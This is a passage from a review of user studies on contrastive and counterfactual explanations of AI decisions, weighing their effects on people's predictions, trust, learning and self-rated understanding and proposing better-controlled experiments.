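In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) included both comparisons. They asked 127 people to predict the answers of an invented app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person's stomach was full.

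Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. With that answer, one group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any feedback or explanation, and rated their satisfaction and trust at the end:

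| What people read | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would give about 50%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, but only by about four correct answers out of 80. The counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the group that read causes.

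The counterfactual also gives the app's answer for a second case, John with 3 units, which the causal explanation does not. By the end of the first phase, the counterfactual group had in effect seen the app's answers to 80 cases, while the other groups had seen 40. Warren and colleagues suggest that this extra information may be why people rated the causal explanations poorly. It could also explain the difference in accuracy, in which case a list of extra examples might have worked just as well.

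People improved between the two phases on questions about sex or a full stomach, but not on questions about units of alcohol, weight or drinking time, whichever explanation they had read. They seem to learn more easily from features with two possible values than from amounts. That is discouraging for explanations of loan decisions, because the features applicants can change are mostly amounts.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported a better understanding of the app than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

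*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested a different form of counterfactual in a newer experiment, in which 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. They were randomly assigned to see no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual given as ranges. The counterfactuals showed how the house would have to differ for the AI to predict a price 50,000 lower. A single counterfactual gives one new value for each feature that changes, such as a living area of 95 square metres, while a range might run from 90 to 100.

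The experiment had three parts:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to rely on the AI's estimate or their own.

In the first part, people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, but the other two groups did not. In the second part, no kind of explanation made a significant difference to people's estimates of the true price or their predictions of the AI's output.

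Röber and colleagues report that they found no significant differences between explanation types. Their tests don't support their abstract's claim that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", which give ranges, over the other types. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced errors by 0.16 on a standardized scale, single counterfactuals by 0.12 and SHAP scores by 0.10. The effect of ranges was statistically significant and the effect of single counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), but the two effects are nearly the same size.

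The abstract also describes the result as improved understanding of the model. But people could see the AI's prediction when they made those better estimates, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. This is plausible, since the group that saw ranges also chose the AI more often in the third part. Predicting the AI's answer without seeing it tests understanding more directly, and nobody benefited on that test.

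These results are consistent with the small benefit that Yin and Neubig found from naming a foil. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations may help people predict a model's behavior a little, but there is no good evidence so far that they help more than other explanations containing the same information.

### Satisfaction and trust

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactuals. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly on either rating from showing the outcome alone, so the gap between them may reflect dislike of the causal explanations as much as liking for counterfactuals. The causal explanations were rather thin, since each pointed to a single figure already on the screen.

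*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares contrastive explanations with much fuller ones. It studies programs that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences, and can explain an action by listing which of these led to it. Suppose such a program fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" lists six things, including that the program wanted kitchen coffee, that it preferred this to coffee from a shop, and that a colleague who has a coffee machine was out. The answer to "why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing one?" lists only two of the six: the program had a card, and it preferred using its own.

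Contrastive explanations save a lot of reading in complicated cases. Winikoff generated 1,000 random programs of this kind and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full explanation had more than about ten items.

The test on people used a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios each. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 of them. Participants trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, while the medians with full explanations were between 3.0 and 3.2.

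However, people who saw no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who saw none. Long explanations may therefore have reduced trust, and the contrastive ones may have been short enough to avoid this without increasing trust themselves.

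At the end, all participants saw both kinds of explanation and said which they preferred. They favoured the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups' ratings of explanation quality and their views on whether the level of detail was right did not differ significantly in any scenario. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation does badly when its foil isn't an alternative the person had in mind. In one scenario, the robot explained why it had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to turn. Someone who had never thought of tossing it might have wanted to know that.

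Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to a short set of trust questions disagreed with their answers to a longer set. Removing careless respondents is reasonable, but selecting people by their answers about trust is risky when trust is one of the outcomes.

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes the machines as trustworthy, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would also help people distrust a faulty one. Röber and colleagues measured trust by what people did, which is better than asking them. People who had seen ranges relied on the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, although the difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. People's errors were generally smaller when they relied on the AI, so relying on it was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues used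 only one model, and they accept that testing whether trust is warranted would require models of different accuracy.

Some studies lack the comparison that would show whether counterfactuals had any effect. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that turns counterfactuals into advice on reducing the risk of heart disease. Between 82% and 94% of the 34 participants completed each of three tasks, such as finding ways to lower a sample patient's risk. No group used the chatbot or the counterfactuals alone, so these figures don't show which of them helped.

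Bhattacharya and colleagues compared people who had used chatbots before with people with little or no such experience. The novices did significantly worse on the tasks but trusted the chatbot about as much. About 29% of them looked at the charts that could have confirmed its advice, compared with 65% of the experienced users.

### Making better decisions

The best evidence in favour of contrastive explanation comes from an experiment on whether people learn from an AI's advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. People without help chose correctly about 30% of the time.

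In the usual kind of explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", the AI recommends pilates for Natalie and lists everything in its favour: it is gentle, builds strength and flexibility, and people do it indoors in groups. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates is better because it does more for flexibility. To predict the human choice, the researchers trained a separate model on earlier participants' answers. GPT-4 then wrote out the differences in plain sentences.

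Each participant answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The table gives the results of the last five, adjusted for how well people did on the first five. It also shows how often people followed the AI when it was wrong:

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
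| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own stated choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |

People who saw contrasts with a likely choice learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was eight percentage points, which is less than half a question on a five-question test but a respectable gain from 14 practice questions. While they had the AI's help, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, at 56% and 58%.

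The group that saw random contrasts got explanations with the same layout as the ones about likely choices, differing only in the foil. Random contrasts raised the score by two points over one-sided explanations, and likely foils raised it by another six. This suggests that the right foil matters more than the contrastive format. But the six-point difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and Buçinca and colleagues report no test of the two-point one. They point out that even a random exercise was often a fairly sensible alternative, which may have made the six-point difference smaller than it would be elsewhere.

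The group whose explanations used each person's own choice as the foil did not learn significantly more than the group with one-sided explanations, even though the foil didn't have to be guessed. This may be because people whose choice matched the AI's got a one-sided explanation, so this group saw fewer contrasts. The predicted foil was also always a popular wrong answer, and reading about common mistakes may be useful even to someone who wasn't about to make one.

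Comparisons with the group that had no AI help are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help, but apparently not from the group without it, which makes the help look more effective than it was. This shouldn't affect the comparison between contrastive and one-sided explanations, because the same exclusion rule applied to both.

Contrastive explanations did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it well over half the time, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Across all the groups with AI, only 14% of answers in these cases were correct, compared with 29% for people who had no AI. But this wasn't a fair test of whether a contrast can help people notice errors. Whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so the explanation compared two wrong choices and supported one of them.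 Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when it gave reasons both for and against a claim. That design seems more promising where the AI often makes mistakes.

The participants learned about exercise, and nobody asked them to predict what the AI would do. The result therefore supports using contrastive explanations to teach people a task, but doesn't show that they help people understand a model. It also comes from a single session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. It may not apply to refused applicants, who have no series of similar decisions to practise on.

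Other research suggests that contrastive and counterfactual explanations can help people judge what went wrong. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary ones, but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss. In a study that Warren and colleagues cite, explanations of how an input would have to change helped people more than other kinds of explanation did to spot unfair treatment in individual cases. This fits Wachter and colleagues' aim of giving people grounds to contest a decision, which may be a better use for counterfactuals than teaching people to predict a model.

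### Whether ratings reveal understanding

People's answers about whether they understand a model may not be informative, although asking them is much easier than testing them. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. People who had to state their own choice first felt less competent and less free than those who saw the predicted contrast straight away, but the two groups' learning did not differ significantly. A designer who relied on these ratings alone would reject the method of asking for a choice first, even though it taught people about as much.

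Separate ratings may also measure much the same thing. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including satisfaction, trust, feasibility and how well they understood the wording. Every pair of scales except complexity and fairness was significantly correlated. Domnich and colleagues think people probably judge the explanation as a whole. Similarly, a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in five scales in the ratings that Liedeker and colleagues collected. If a study reports higher satisfaction, trust and perceived understanding, these may therefore be a single effect.

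Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a condition under which ratings did carry some information. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured band was meant to show which stretch the AI had used. For one group, the band was in exactly the right place. For the others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more:

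| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Said they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people with the least accurate explanations had learned almost nothing, yet more than a third of them said they understood the AI. With 85% overlap, people were right 62.5% of the time, which was not conclusively different from full overlap. When the band was in exactly the right place, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. With less accurate bands, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

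This part of the analysis was exploratory, and each group had only about 50 people. It also covered highlighted regions, which resemble importance scores more than counterfactuals. Still, it suggests that ratings are least informative when an explanation is inaccurate.

Good predictions don't prove full understanding either. When given fully correct explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern the AI used. The others may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

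A counterfactual checked by running the model is at least correct about that one input. Ratings might therefore be more informative for counterfactuals than for importance scores, which can mislead in ways that readers can't see. Nobody seems to have tested this. Baer and colleagues suggest extending their approach to counterfactuals, though that would require a different definition of "correct".

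### Separating contrast from brevity, format and information

An explanation that names a foil usually differs in other ways from the explanation it is compared with. It contained an extra fact in Warren and colleagues' experiment, it was shorter in Winikoff's, and it had a different layout and mentioned what other people would choose in Buçinca and colleagues'. Any of these differences could produce a benefit unrelated to contrast.

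To separate the effect of information, researchers could give two groups the same facts in different words. For the alcohol app, three messages would be enough:

- John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. James drank 3 units, is otherwise just like John, and is under the limit.
- John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.

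If people who also read about James do better than people who read only about John, the extra case helps. If people who read the counterfactual do better still, the counterfactual form itself also helps.

A small smart-home study, *From Facts to Foils* (2025), came close by accident to making this comparison. It showed 17 people counterfactual and causal explanations of what a home system had done in six scenes. In some scenes, nothing relevant could be changed, so the two explanations differed only in wording. A larger experiment could use many such scenes, along with others in which the counterfactual adds information, and test whether people's preferences differ between the two kinds of scene.

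To separate the effect of contrast from that of brevity, a study needs a control group whose explanations are equally short. In the coffee example, one group could read the two reasons that separate fact from foil, while another reads two of the six reasons chosen at random, or the two that mattered most to the decision. If people trust all the short explanations equally, contrast had little to do with Winikoff's result. But people don't always rate shorter explanations higher. Keane and colleagues mention experiments in which people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features above those that changed only one.

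Format is the easiest to control. Röber and colleagues randomly assigned people to read their explanations as sentences, as a table or as a picture, and accounted for the format in their analysis. The random foils in the exercise experiment are a better control, because they keep the contrastive layout and change only its content. That experiment would have benefited from another group, given a one-sided explanation followed by the remark that many people would choose resistance training. This would have shown whether people learned from the comparison or from a warning about a common mistake.

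The central claim, that an explanation should address the foil the person has in mind, should be tested with an experiment like the one by Baer and colleagues, who varied one property in steps and kept everything else the same. Participants would first say what they expected the model to do. All three groups would do this, because committing to an answer can change how people treat advice. The explanations would then use the participant's own foil in all cases for one group, half of the cases for another, and none for the third, with the same length and layout throughout. If the foil matters as much as Miller and others believe, people should predict and decide less well as the share of matching foils falls.
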